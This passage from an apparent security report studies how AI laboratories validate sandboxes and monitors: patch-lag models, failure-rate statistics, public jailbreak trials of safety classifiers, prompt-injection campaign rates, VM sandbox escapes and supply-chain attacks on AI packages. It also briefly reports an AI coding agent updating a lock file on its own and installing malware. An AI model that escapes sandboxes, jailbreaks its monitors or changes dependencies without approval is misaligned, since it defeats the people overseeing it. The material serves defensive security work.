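The table is based on a fixed set of flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows that continued discovery and repair can eventually cover all possible attacks if their number is finite. If the number keeps growing, defenders can still eventually cover any particular attack, but at every moment some other attack remains open.

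In a component that keeps gaining features, exposure settles at a level that depends on the rate of new flaws. If developers add n flaws a day, the expected number of exposed flaws in the long run is

n · (L + (a/(a + b)) · (1/b))

Every flaw waits L days for repair. Attackers find a share a/(a + b) of the flaws first, and each of those stays secret for another 1/b days on average.

With ten new flaws a year, the old search rates and a six-week lag, 1.2 flaws are waiting for repair and 3.7 are known only to attackers, for a total of 4.9. When both sides search ten times as hard, the number known only to attackers drops to 0.4, but the number waiting for repair stays at 1.2. The lag's share of the exposure rises from about a quarter to three quarters. Halving the lag would now reduce the total by 38%, compared with 12% before.

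*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) likewise treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. In its main model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so more searching cannot make up for patches that come too late.

### Patching speed as part of maturity

The repair lag includes both the time maintainers take to release a fix and the time the people who run the software take to install it. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. The average for all the flaws will probably be longer, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the flaws that are quick to fix get patched first.

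Installation usually takes longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and 107 days for others, based on data from February 2026. Rapid7, a security company, found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure, as reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). An organisation that patches at the usual speed is therefore still exposed long after most attacks have begun. If a laboratory took 87 days to install each fix, on top of two weeks for the maintainers, the model's exposure would peak at about 16 of the 30 flaws.

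The exposure can also begin before any fix is public. Maintainers traditionally keep a flaw secret until they have a patch ready. But Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who had only a rough idea of what an unpublished flaw involved, and whose AI agents still found it. The model's assumption that attackers learn of a flaw immediately is therefore less pessimistic than it sounds.

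A quick patch may be incomplete. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders that repaired the code between attacks. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. These rounds were part of continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials, and human maintainers may do better. The results still suggest checking whether a project's past fixes held, as well as how quickly they were made.

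A laboratory comparing mature components should therefore measure how long recent fixes took from report to release and how long its own engineers took to install them, as well as how long the fixes took to reach the version it runs. Of two components with similar records, the one with the shorter total time is the better choice. In the model, if search becomes ten times as fast, the lag has to become roughly ten times shorter, falling from six weeks to about four days, to prevent most of the initial rise in exposure.

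How quickly a laboratory can patch depends partly on how it runs its systems. A kernel fix takes effect only after a reboot, for example, so machines that run agents for weeks at a time need a way to pause or move that work. A laboratory that can't interrupt its agents will patch slowly even if the maintainers release fixes quickly.

An organisation can repair custom code faster because it both writes and installs the fix. In the first three weeks of a scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, and Anthropic attributes much of that speed to companies fixing their own code. The owner has to find a flaw before fixing it, so it must also pay for the search. At prices like those in the OpenBSD study, the search is affordable for a program of a few thousand lines. A laboratory can also search the components it reuses, and Anthropic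 has committed to scanning every open-source package it adopts.

Old software that nobody maintains fares worst under this rule. Attackers can keep searching it for flaws with better models each year, and every flaw they find remains exploitable until the laboratory itself repairs or replaces the component.

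## Deciding how much attack counts as validation

A component's record from before 2026 should be heavily discounted, and a new custom safeguard has no record. A laboratory can make up for either by running new attacks itself, hiring a team to do so or offering prizes to the public. It then has to decide how many failed attacks are enough. Engineers who certify aircraft controls and industrial shutdown systems have faced a similar question for decades. Their statistics give the minimum amount of testing needed for a given level of trust, but the same amount of testing justifies less trust when a system faces attackers.

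### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose each trial of a safeguard has a chance p of failing, and the trials are independent. All n trials then succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the approximate number of trials needed to support various bounds.

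| Bound on the failure rate | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Trials with one failure, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,700,000 | 4,600,000 |

A buyer can also judge validation by the number of trials. If a vendor's monitor caught all 500 test attacks, it probably misses fewer than 0.6% of similar attacks. At that rate, the monitor could still miss up to 60 attacks a year for an agent that reads 10,000 hostile documents annually.

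The rule fails when the trials aren't independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 attacks and rewords each one 100 times, for a total of 30,000 trials. If all the rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the laboratory has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The laboratory therefore needs to count distinct attacks as well as attempts.

When a test attack succeeds and developers fix the flaw, the repaired program is a new version, so strictly its count of trials without a failure restarts at zero. A more lenient tester keeps the earlier trials but still counts the failure, which raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

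### From past time to future time

Some safeguards run continuously, so their record consists of hours instead of trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a failure-free period says about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after a clean period of length t, the chance of getting through a further period s is

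t / (t + s)

A system has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. A sandbox that has run for a year without failing has a 92% chance of lasting another month, a 50% chance of lasting another year and a 9% chance of lasting another ten years.

This fits with the rule of three. After one year without a failure, the highest plausible rate is three failures a year, and at that rate the chance of a second year without a failure is only 5%. Littlewood and Strigini average over all possible rates, including very low ones, which raises the chance to a half.

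An engineer may have other reasons for confidence, such as a very simple design. If those reasons count for as much as nine clean years of operation, the engineer starts out 90% confident that the next year will be clean, and one clean year raises that to 91%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the engineer's judgement about the design.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, described a related limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The strictest aircraft requirements allow about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that, which would take about 342,000 years on one computer and still take 34 years on 10,000.

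A large AI company could accumulate the hours faster. With 100,000 sandboxes always running, three billion hours would take less than three and a half years. But agents would spend nearly all of that time on ordinary work such as writing code, so the hours would be poor evidence about attacks.

Butler and Finelli also ruled out the shortcut of combining two less reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates. If two layers of defence each miss 1 attack in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in a million. But independence is a claim about very rare events, so a laboratory would need about three million trials of the combined system to check it directly, and the shortcut would not avoid that testing. An attacker who knows about both layers will also look for attacks that pass both.

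### What "proven in use" requires

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It lets engineers reuse a part based on its operating history if the part qualifies as "proven in use". To qualify, a part must have a clearly restricted and specified function. The evidence must concern one specific configuration, used in conditions identical or sufficiently close to the new ones. Past operation counts only if people would have detected and reported any failures.

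The standard's guidance on existing software also suggests how much operating experience is needed, and its figures all follow from the rule of three. At 95% confidence, a function that acts only on demand needs 300 failure-free demands for the lowest of the four safety levels and 300,000 for the highest. Software that runs continuously needs 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest level and 3 billion for the highest.

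Much of the software that people call mature would not qualify. The Linux kernel has run for far more than three billion hours, but its function is hardly restricted, its users configure it in many different ways, and nobody reports most of its failures. An ordinary proxy that does one narrow job, with the same settings in every deployment, would come closer.

The standard also favours parts that stay the same, while security depends on installing patches quickly. A laboratory that updates its kernel every week never runs one version long enough to build a record. It can reasonably carry over evidence about code that an update left unchanged, as long as it tests the changed parts and their effects on the rest. It shouldn't refuse a patch to preserve a clean record, because that record is no evidence that the kernel will withstand an attacker who has read the announcement of the flaw.

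IEC 61508 is mainly about accidents. Where someone could foreseeably attack a system on purpose, it calls for a separate analysis of security threats.

### Estimating what searchers missed

Tests that do find flaws can also help estimate how many remain, provided more than one team looked. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

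Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team found two thirds of the second team's flaws. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws, its 20 must come from a total of 30:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different flaws, which leaves 5. The margin of error is wide with numbers this small. By a standard formula, it is about seven flaws either way, so the number left could be anywhere from 0 to 11.

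The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and when they aren't, the estimate is too low. If the component has 30 flaws that both teams can find and 40 that neither can, the expected results are still 20, 15 and 10. The teams would again estimate that 5 flaws remain, when the true number is 45. Teams that use the same AI model are especially prone to this problem.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team searches the network code and the other searches the file handling, they will find few of the same flaws, however thorough they are. The teams should search the same code, using different methods and without seeing each other's results.

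With many searchers, a laboratory can use the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It gives the chance that the next find will be new:

chance that the next find is new ≈ flaws found exactly once / total number of finds

Suppose a bounty programme receives 200 valid reports, and 30 of them each describe a flaw that no other report describes. The chance that the next report will describe a new flaw is about 30/200, or 15%. The reasoning is that if you removed one of the 200 reports at random, there would be a 15% chance that none of the others described the same flaw.

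In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this kind of estimate to fuzzing by treating each generated input as a draw. The estimate helps the laboratory decide when to stop. If the estimate is 15%, the laboratory can expect about one new flaw for every seven reports, and at 1%, one for every hundred.

The estimate allows for flaws of unequal difficulty, but it applies only to more searching of the same kind. It also doesn't give the number of flaws left, since the same 15% could come from one fairly easy flaw or a thousand very hard ones. The estimate needs many separate finders. With the two teams above, 15 of the 35 finds were unique to one team, which would give 43%. If 5 of 30 equally easy flaws remained, the figure should be 17%. The method goes wrong here because no team reports the same flaw twice.

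Both methods depend on duplicate reports, which most contests discourage. In kernelCTF, a standing contest for attacks on the Linux kernel, Google restricts one class of target to the first submission for each long-term kernel version. Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites and runs code for AI agents, published a list of known duplicates when it opened its sandbox to attackers. Both policies save money but lose information about how many flaws remain. Zero Day Initiative (2026), which runs the Pwn2Own hacking contests, does pay something for entries that include known flaws. At its 2026 Berlin event, an entrant who attacked Red Hat Linux with two flaws received $7,000 even though one was already known. A laboratory could do the same and record every duplicate.

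### From attempts to campaigns

Unlike random tests, attackers choose their inputs. If only one 64-bit number triggers a flaw, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need 585 years to try them all, and 30,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it. Someone who reads the code can see which number it is and enter it on the first try.

Attackers learn from failed attempts, so their attempts aren't independent. A failure rate measured on single attempts can be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker will achieve. The rate per campaign is more useful, meaning the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a series of attempts on the same target.

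Anthropic gives both figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on a test of prompt injection from the company Gray Swan. Single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but after 100 adaptive attempts the success rate was 5–6%. If the attempts had been independent, the expected rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%

The measured rate is lower, which is surprising if attackers learn as they go. Rounding may explain this, since a single-attempt rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and compound to 5.8% over repeated attempts. The targets may also differ. If most test scenarios resist almost every attack and a few are easy to break, further attempts mostly fail against the same resistant scenarios. In either case, a persistent attacker's chance of success is 50 to 60 times the single-attempt rate.

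These explanations lead to different forecasts for longer campaigns. If every further hundred attempts had a 5.5% chance of succeeding, 1,000 attempts would succeed 43% of the time. If the scenarios that held out were resistant, the rate would barely rise above 6%. A laboratory would have to run longer campaigns to find out which explanation is right.

Validation takes many more attempts when a laboratory counts campaigns instead of individual attempts. To show that fewer than 1% of campaigns succeed, it needs about 300 campaigns without a success, which is 30,000 attempts if each campaign has 100. If it counted those attempts individually, it would seem to have shown a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

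An average can also hide an attack that nearly always works. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, one prompt succeeded in 24 of 25 repetitions. If one attack in a thousand works that often and the others never work, the average success rate is about 0.1%. But an attacker who finds that one can use it on every user until somebody notices.

### What public trials found

Anthropic tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, monitors that block a chat model from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers, in an invitation-only round. In February 2025, it invited the public to attack the classifiers, mainly to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the forbidden questions. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) describes a trial of firewall rules the company wrote to block attacks on a serious flaw in web software. Vercel tested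 its sandbox in a separate contest in August 2026.

| Trial | Scale | Prizes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, classifier prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 each | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public classifier trial, 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Vercel, firewall rules, 2025 | 116 researchers | Over $1 million paid | 20 updates to the firewall in 48 hours |
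| Vercel, sandbox, 2026 | Two weeks | Up to $50,000 a report and $1 million in all | A critical flaw, in the Linux kernel |
| Pwn2Own Berlin, 2026 | Three days | $1,298,250 paid | 47 previously unknown flaws |

Anthropic's two rounds of testing show that finding no jailbreak can be weak evidence of robustness. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a rate as high as one per thousand hours. The public trial produced one in about 3,700 hours, which is within that bound. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the classifiers would have had only a 45% chance of lasting another 3,700 hours without one.

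That calculation gives the first round too much credit, because the two rounds tested different systems. The first round tested a prototype that refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical to use, and Anthropic rebuilt the classifiers before the public trial. People who cited the clean 3,000 hours as evidence about the later version were citing a test of the prototype.

The total hours are also weaker evidence than they seem. Participants in the public trial spent an average of about 11 hours each, and many may have been beginners. A full-time team of five would work about 10,000 hours in a year, more than both rounds combined. A laboratory worried about well-funded attackers should compare its tests with that level of effort.

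In the firewall trial, Vercel updated its defences while researchers were attacking them. This was a sensible way to improve the product, but it meant the researchers attacked a series of versions. Only attempts made after the last update are direct evidence about the final version.

For the sandbox contest, Vercel told participants how its defences worked. Each customer's code runs in a container inside its own Firecracker virtual machine, and Vercel relies on the virtual machine as the security boundary. Participants didn't have to spend time working out the design, so their two weeks of searching covered more than it would have if Vercel had kept the design secret.

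The critical finding came from Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security firm pwn.ai, who worked with an AI model. Vercel confirmed in its report, covered in The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), that he could read some of the host computer's memory from inside one of its live sandboxes. He took full control of a host only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. According to Vercel, no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

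The first accounts put the flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that Firecracker relies on to run virtual machines. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), for example, repeated that description from Vercel's chief executive. Later technical reports traced the flaw to networking code in the host computer's kernel, outside both KVM and Firecracker. Waiting for the technical report before recording which component failed would help avoid this kind of error.

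In another test shortly before, in September, an AI agent found ways out of virtual machines based on QEMU and KVM but could not complete an escape from Firecracker (Antipov, 2026, *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*). That result may well be accurate for Firecracker's own code. But a customer's security depends on everything an attacker can reach from inside the virtual machine, which here included the host's networking code. pwn.ai found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox, so a review of the settings would not have prevented the problem.

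The flaw was in the standard kernel, so the fix also protects other companies that install it, though the same shared code had left other cloud providers at risk.

The contest seems to have missed at least one flaw. Six weeks after it closed, the security startup AIR announced a flaw in the sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the flaw appeared to be longstanding and that Vercel told AIR it needed time to fix it. The contest had offered to pay for ways around the network restrictions, according to Techzine's *Vercel offers $1 million for hacking its AI sandbox* (2026). If the flaw was present in August, the contest failed to reveal it in two weeks, even with a $1 million prize pool.

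Prizes have to compete with what researchers can earn elsewhere. The Zero Day Initiative's Pwn2Own rules offer $50,000 for an escape from a KVM virtual machine, $150,000 for VMware ESXi and $250,000 for Microsoft's Hyper-V. In July 2026, Google paid $250,000 for a different flaw, in KVM itself, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Google's payment was five times Vercel's highest prize. If nobody had claimed Vercel's prizes, the reason might have been that the best researchers took their findings to a better-paying programme.

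Pwn2Own's total of 47 flaws in three days also doesn't measure how quickly people find flaws, because entrants usually arrive with attacks they have prepared over weeks or months. The public result leaves out most of the work, including the efforts of people who prepared for the contest but found nothing.

### A checklist for counting exposure

A laboratory can ask the same questions of a vendor's test results, a component's public history or its own bounty programme.

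1. Could the attackers have broken something comparable? Ask what they had broken before and how much time the most skilled of them spent. Eleven hours from each of 300 volunteers is no substitute for months of work by a specialist team.

2. Did they know the design? They should have started with the documentation and, ideally, the source code. A clean result from people who knew nothing about the design says little about an employee or a patient outsider who does.

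3. Did they have a reason to report what they found? Compare the reward with what the same finding would earn elsewhere, and check whether the rules allowed publication.

4. Did they attack the same version and configuration that the laboratory will run? Pwn2Own and kernelCTF both specify versions for their targets, which makes this easy to check. Look for differences in the host kernel, the network rules and the list of permitted destinations, and for any later updates.

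5. Did anyone record the effort? The discovery of flaws in public software mostly lacks such records, but a laboratory that commissions a test can require them. It should ask for hours, attempts, distinct attacks, complete campaigns and duplicate findings, including those from participants who found nothing. Without a count of trials or hours, a clean result can't support a numerical bound.

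## Pricing the supply-chain risk of reused components

Tests and past attacks are evidence about the version of a component they targeted. An update replaces that version, usually with a safer one, but an attacker who gains control of updates can replace it with malware. A laboratory that reuses a component therefore has to trust its maintainers, their accounts and their publishing systems for as long as it installs their updates.

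A component's age doesn't protect against a compromised release. LiteLLM, a Python package that passes requests to AI models from many companies, had over 95 million downloads a month when an attacker published two malicious versions in March 2026, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog. Estimates of remaining flaws based on the age of code don't cover such releases, because the malicious code is new and the estimates only account for accidental flaws that people gradually find and repair. Popularity may raise the risk, because it attracts attackers.

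### Five ways a reused component can fail

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest flaw | A developer makes a mistake in a shared library, and every program that uses the library inherits it | Log4Shell, 2021 |
| Malicious release | An attacker publishes malware under the project's name, with a stolen key or through its automated publishing system | LiteLLM, 2026 |
| Captured maintainer | An attacker gains a maintainer's own authority and can change the source code as well as the release | xz Utils, 2024 |
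| Abandoned project | The maintainers stop repairing the software, but people keep running it | Terrarium, 2026 |
| Changed remote service | The operator of a service changes it after the laboratory has approved it | polyfill.io, 2024 |

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write logs. It entered the code in 2013, and a researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported it to the maintainers on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, about a week after the first known attacks. US officials estimated that it affected hundreds of millions of devices. Flaws commonly go unpublished for years. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of the main registry for JavaScript packages, found a median of 71 months between a package's first vulnerable version and the publication of the flaw.

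An attacker could use Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging library, to take over a program by getting it to log a certain kind of text. Safety tooling constantly logs text from models, web pages and users' files, so a monitor or proxy that used Log4j would have been badly exposed.

### Compromised AI packages

Attackers have reached AI developers through malicious releases several times. For about five days in December 2022, people who installed test builds of PyTorch, a library for training models, could receive a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's dependencies. In December 2024, malicious versions of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. The LiteLLM attack is better documented than either of these.

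PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, describes two attacks in its *Incident Report* on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026). In the first, an attacker obtained a publishing key through a compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, and uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM. The first report of malware came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time they had over 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching whatever version was newest. The similar attack on Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes.

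The malware in the LiteLLM packages stole passwords and keys as soon as someone installed them. A researcher whose computer it had disrupted was the first to raise the alarm, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Malware that caused no disruption might have gone unnoticed for longer. A test harness or monitor that calls models from several companies could easily use LiteLLM, and would probably store its keys for all of them in one place.

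On 11 May 2026, an attacker directly compromised guardrails-ai, a safeguard library that developers use to check language models' output. Researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

An attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, affected two AI laboratories. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026). An outside researcher detected them within 20 minutes, but malware had already reached two employees' computers at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps are genuine, so the company replaced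 the certificates and required Mac users to update their apps.

OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems or customer data. It was already rolling out a setting that stops computers from installing very new packages, but those two computers didn't have it yet.

The same campaign used a developer's computer at Mistral, a French AI company, to publish malicious versions of the company's packages. Mistral removed them after about three hours (Mistral, 2026). The JavaScript versions did nothing because they depended on a missing file, but the Python version stole credentials. Mistral also told customers to check their caches and container images, since removing a package from a public registry doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

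### Captured maintainers and worms

The xz Utils attack took much more patience. Nearly every Linux system includes xz Utils, a set of compression tools, and on some systems its library also loads into the program that handles remote logins. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, gained its maintainer's trust, and then published a version with a hidden backdoor on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed the backdoor 34 days later, after investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower.

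The backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux by then. If it had spread to stable ones, an attacker could have logged in to servers that run sandboxes without first escaping from a sandbox. The usual signs of a healthy project did not help expose it, because the person releasing the updates was a genuine maintainer.

Most attackers who take over an account are faster and less careful. In September 2025, one of them phished the maintainer of chalk and debug, two small JavaScript packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that malicious versions of these and about a dozen related packages were available for roughly two hours. Together, the packages are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* notes that the maintainer had been using two-factor login codes.

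The Shai-Hulud worm, a piece of malware that copies itself, appeared in the same month. It stole developers' publishing keys and used them to infect their other packages. New waves followed in November 2025 and in 2026, including the TanStack attack. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a version from August 2026 that began with one maintainer's GitHub account and spread to more than 430 packages. The two billion figure in the title measures the packages' popularity, and far fewer people will have installed the malicious versions.

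Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September, four new npm releases carried a Shai-Hulud worm payload that researchers had already documented. Many tools for running and monitoring agents are JavaScript programs, so a laboratory that has never used the originally infected packages can still receive the worm through another one.

CloudSEK's *The scanner was the weapon* argues that attackers systematically target security software. Its four cases, chosen by a company that sells security services, are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the LiteLLM attack did begin with a vulnerability scanner. Scanners often have access to a company's code and keys, so a laboratory that adds one to check its dependencies should count the scanner as a dependency too.

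### Abandoned components and remote services

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, developed Terrarium, a sandbox for running untrusted code. Jeremy Brown, a security researcher working with AI tools, found that code inside it could break out and take full control of the surrounding container. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) records that Cohere received notice on 19 February 2026 and that the flaw became public on 21 April, 61 days later. Cohere has fixed the flaw in version 1.0.1 but has archived the project and will release no more patches.

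In this case the vulnerable software was a safety tool. Any application that used Terrarium to run code from users or models was at risk, although an outer container could limit the damage. Now that support has ended, a laboratory that keeps version 1.0.1 has to maintain it as it would a custom component, even though its own engineers didn't write the code. Before adopting a small project, a laboratory can check when the project last released a fix, how many people can publish one, and whether its own staff could take over maintenance.

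Unlike an abandoned program, a remote service can change overnight. Many websites loaded a script directly from polyfill.io. A new owner bought the domain and used it in 2024 to send malware to those sites' visitors. Anthropic's engineers point out that a laboratory can read a local tool's code and keep using the same version, but a remote tool can change at any time after approval. They advise trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first. A hosted monitor has the same weakness, because its provider can replace the model and change which actions it flags.

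Some local tools depend on remote code too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration involving a skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts for an AI agent. The skill's script was harmless, but it named a dependency without specifying a version. If an attacker later published a malicious version, the script would install it, even though nothing in the skill had changed. A reviewer could not have found the malware when approving the skill because it did not exist yet.

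### How long to wait before installing a release

Most malicious releases that become public are discovered within hours, so a laboratory can avoid them by waiting a few days.

| Incident | Time until someone detected or removed it |
|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | 20 minutes |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| guardrails-ai, May 2026 | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
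| Mistral's Python package, May 2026 | About 3 hours |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| xz Utils, 2024 | 34 days |
| MALFEX packages, 2023–26 | Up to about 3 years |

The last row comes from *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026), which covers eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. These packages had far fewer users than LiteLLM, which probably helped them stay hidden. The table leaves out undiscovered attacks, so it makes detection look faster than it is.

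*Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, a security engineer, found a similar result in a larger count, where eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. Delaying installation works best for open-source packages, because people discover malicious ones much sooner than traditional supply-chain compromises, according to Google's threat analysts.

While a laboratory waits, it also goes without any security fixes in the new release. To compare the two risks, let m be the chance that a release is malicious and A the share of malicious releases that somebody exposes during the delay. Let v be the chance that the release fixes a flaw that attackers will use, and E the share of such flaws already under attack when the delay ends. Finally, let r be the chance that those attacks reach this particular laboratory while it waits. If both kinds of attack do equal harm,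 waiting is safer when

m · A > v · E · r

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number published in the same period, a rough value for v when the release is a security fix. The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that attacks had begun on 116 of the 495 by the day they were published, and on another 75 within 31 days. If those 75 were spread evenly, about 7 would fall in the first three days, so E is (116 + 7)/495, or about 25%.

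The other values are guesses: 1 release in 100,000 is malicious, a three-day delay exposes 80% of those, and r is 1%. With these values, a laboratory that installs 5,000 releases a year would have about a 5% annual chance of installing a malicious one. The delay would reduce that to 1%. The table shows both sides of the comparison per million releases.

| Type of release | Malicious releases avoided by waiting three days | Attacks through published flaws added by waiting |
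|---|---|---|
| Routine update, where 1 in 100 fixes a published flaw | 8 | 0.3 |
| Security fix | 8 | 35 |
| Fix for a flaw already under attack | 8 | 10,000 |

A laboratory should therefore wait before installing routine updates but install fixes for actively exploited flaws immediately. US federal guidance gives agencies three days to patch some of the most dangerous flaws, and a three-day delay would use up all of that time.

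The choice is less clear for ordinary security fixes. With these numbers, installing immediately is safer if r is above 0.23%. If malicious releases were ten times as common, the threshold would be 2.3%, and the laboratory in the table would do better to wait. r is probably above both thresholds for a proxy that handles text from the open internet, but may be below both for a library in an offline test harness. Engineers can also spend an hour reading the fix, which may catch malware without a three-day wait.

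Malicious releases may deserve more weight than this comparison gives them. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) notes that many ordinary vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, whereas malware can do harm immediately. But published flaws do attract attackers to AI tools. Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including agents and the gateways that pass requests to models.

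Waiting seven days instead of three adds little risk, because E rises only from 25% to 27%. It also avoids few extra attacks, since most malicious releases last only hours. A laboratory would have had to wait more than a month to avoid the xz backdoor, and by day 31 attackers were using 39% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data.

Update tools can apply different delays automatically. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, now waits three days by default for routine updates but not for security fixes. For Python projects that use the package manager uv, this setting excludes anything newer than three days:

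```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

PyPI warns that teams using a cooldown setting to delay dependency updates also need to scan for vulnerabilities, so that the delay doesn't hold up urgent fixes. The setting itself also needs checking. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found one project whose four-day delay had no effect because the setting's name was misspelled. Only 135 of the 1,462 popular projects in the study had adopted a delay by April 2026, and most of those chose seven days.

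Some developers object to delays on principle. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that delays work only because less careful people install the malware first and get hurt. The LiteLLM case supports this, since a victim raised the alarm and users sent PyPI 13 reports. But the researcher who found the TanStack malware worked for a security company, and such companies can examine new releases without waiting for victims. If everyone waited three days, detection would probably be somewhat slower and depend more on these companies. Attackers could also write malware that stays dormant until the usual delay has passed.

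### What other controls stop

Pinning means specifying the exact version of a dependency instead of accepting the newest one. Someone who had pinned LiteLLM to an older version would not have received the malware. A pin must identify the contents as well as the version number, because attackers can sometimes move an existing version label to new code. They did this in March 2025 with tj-actions/changed-files, a tool that thousands of projects use in their automated builds. A lock file would reveal such a change if it recorded a hash for every package, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

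Pinning only the packages that a project names directly is much weaker, because those packages bring in others that remain unpinned. He et al. simulated a year of npm updates and found that pinning direct dependencies increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more packages, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories they studied. They attribute the increase to the way pins can force npm to install extra versions of a package, when it would normally try to share one copy among all the programs that need it.

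A full lock file avoids this problem until someone regenerates it. During the LiteLLM attack, an AI coding agent decided to update a lock file and installed the malware, according to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. A laboratory should therefore require human approval before its agents change lock files. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so someone has to review and install updates regularly.

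Signatures and provenance records show who published a package and which build system produced it. They help when a thief uses a stolen key to upload a release from somewhere else, but not when the attacker controls the real build system. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the TanStack malware came out of the project's own release pipeline. The ChainDrop releases also had valid signed provenance.

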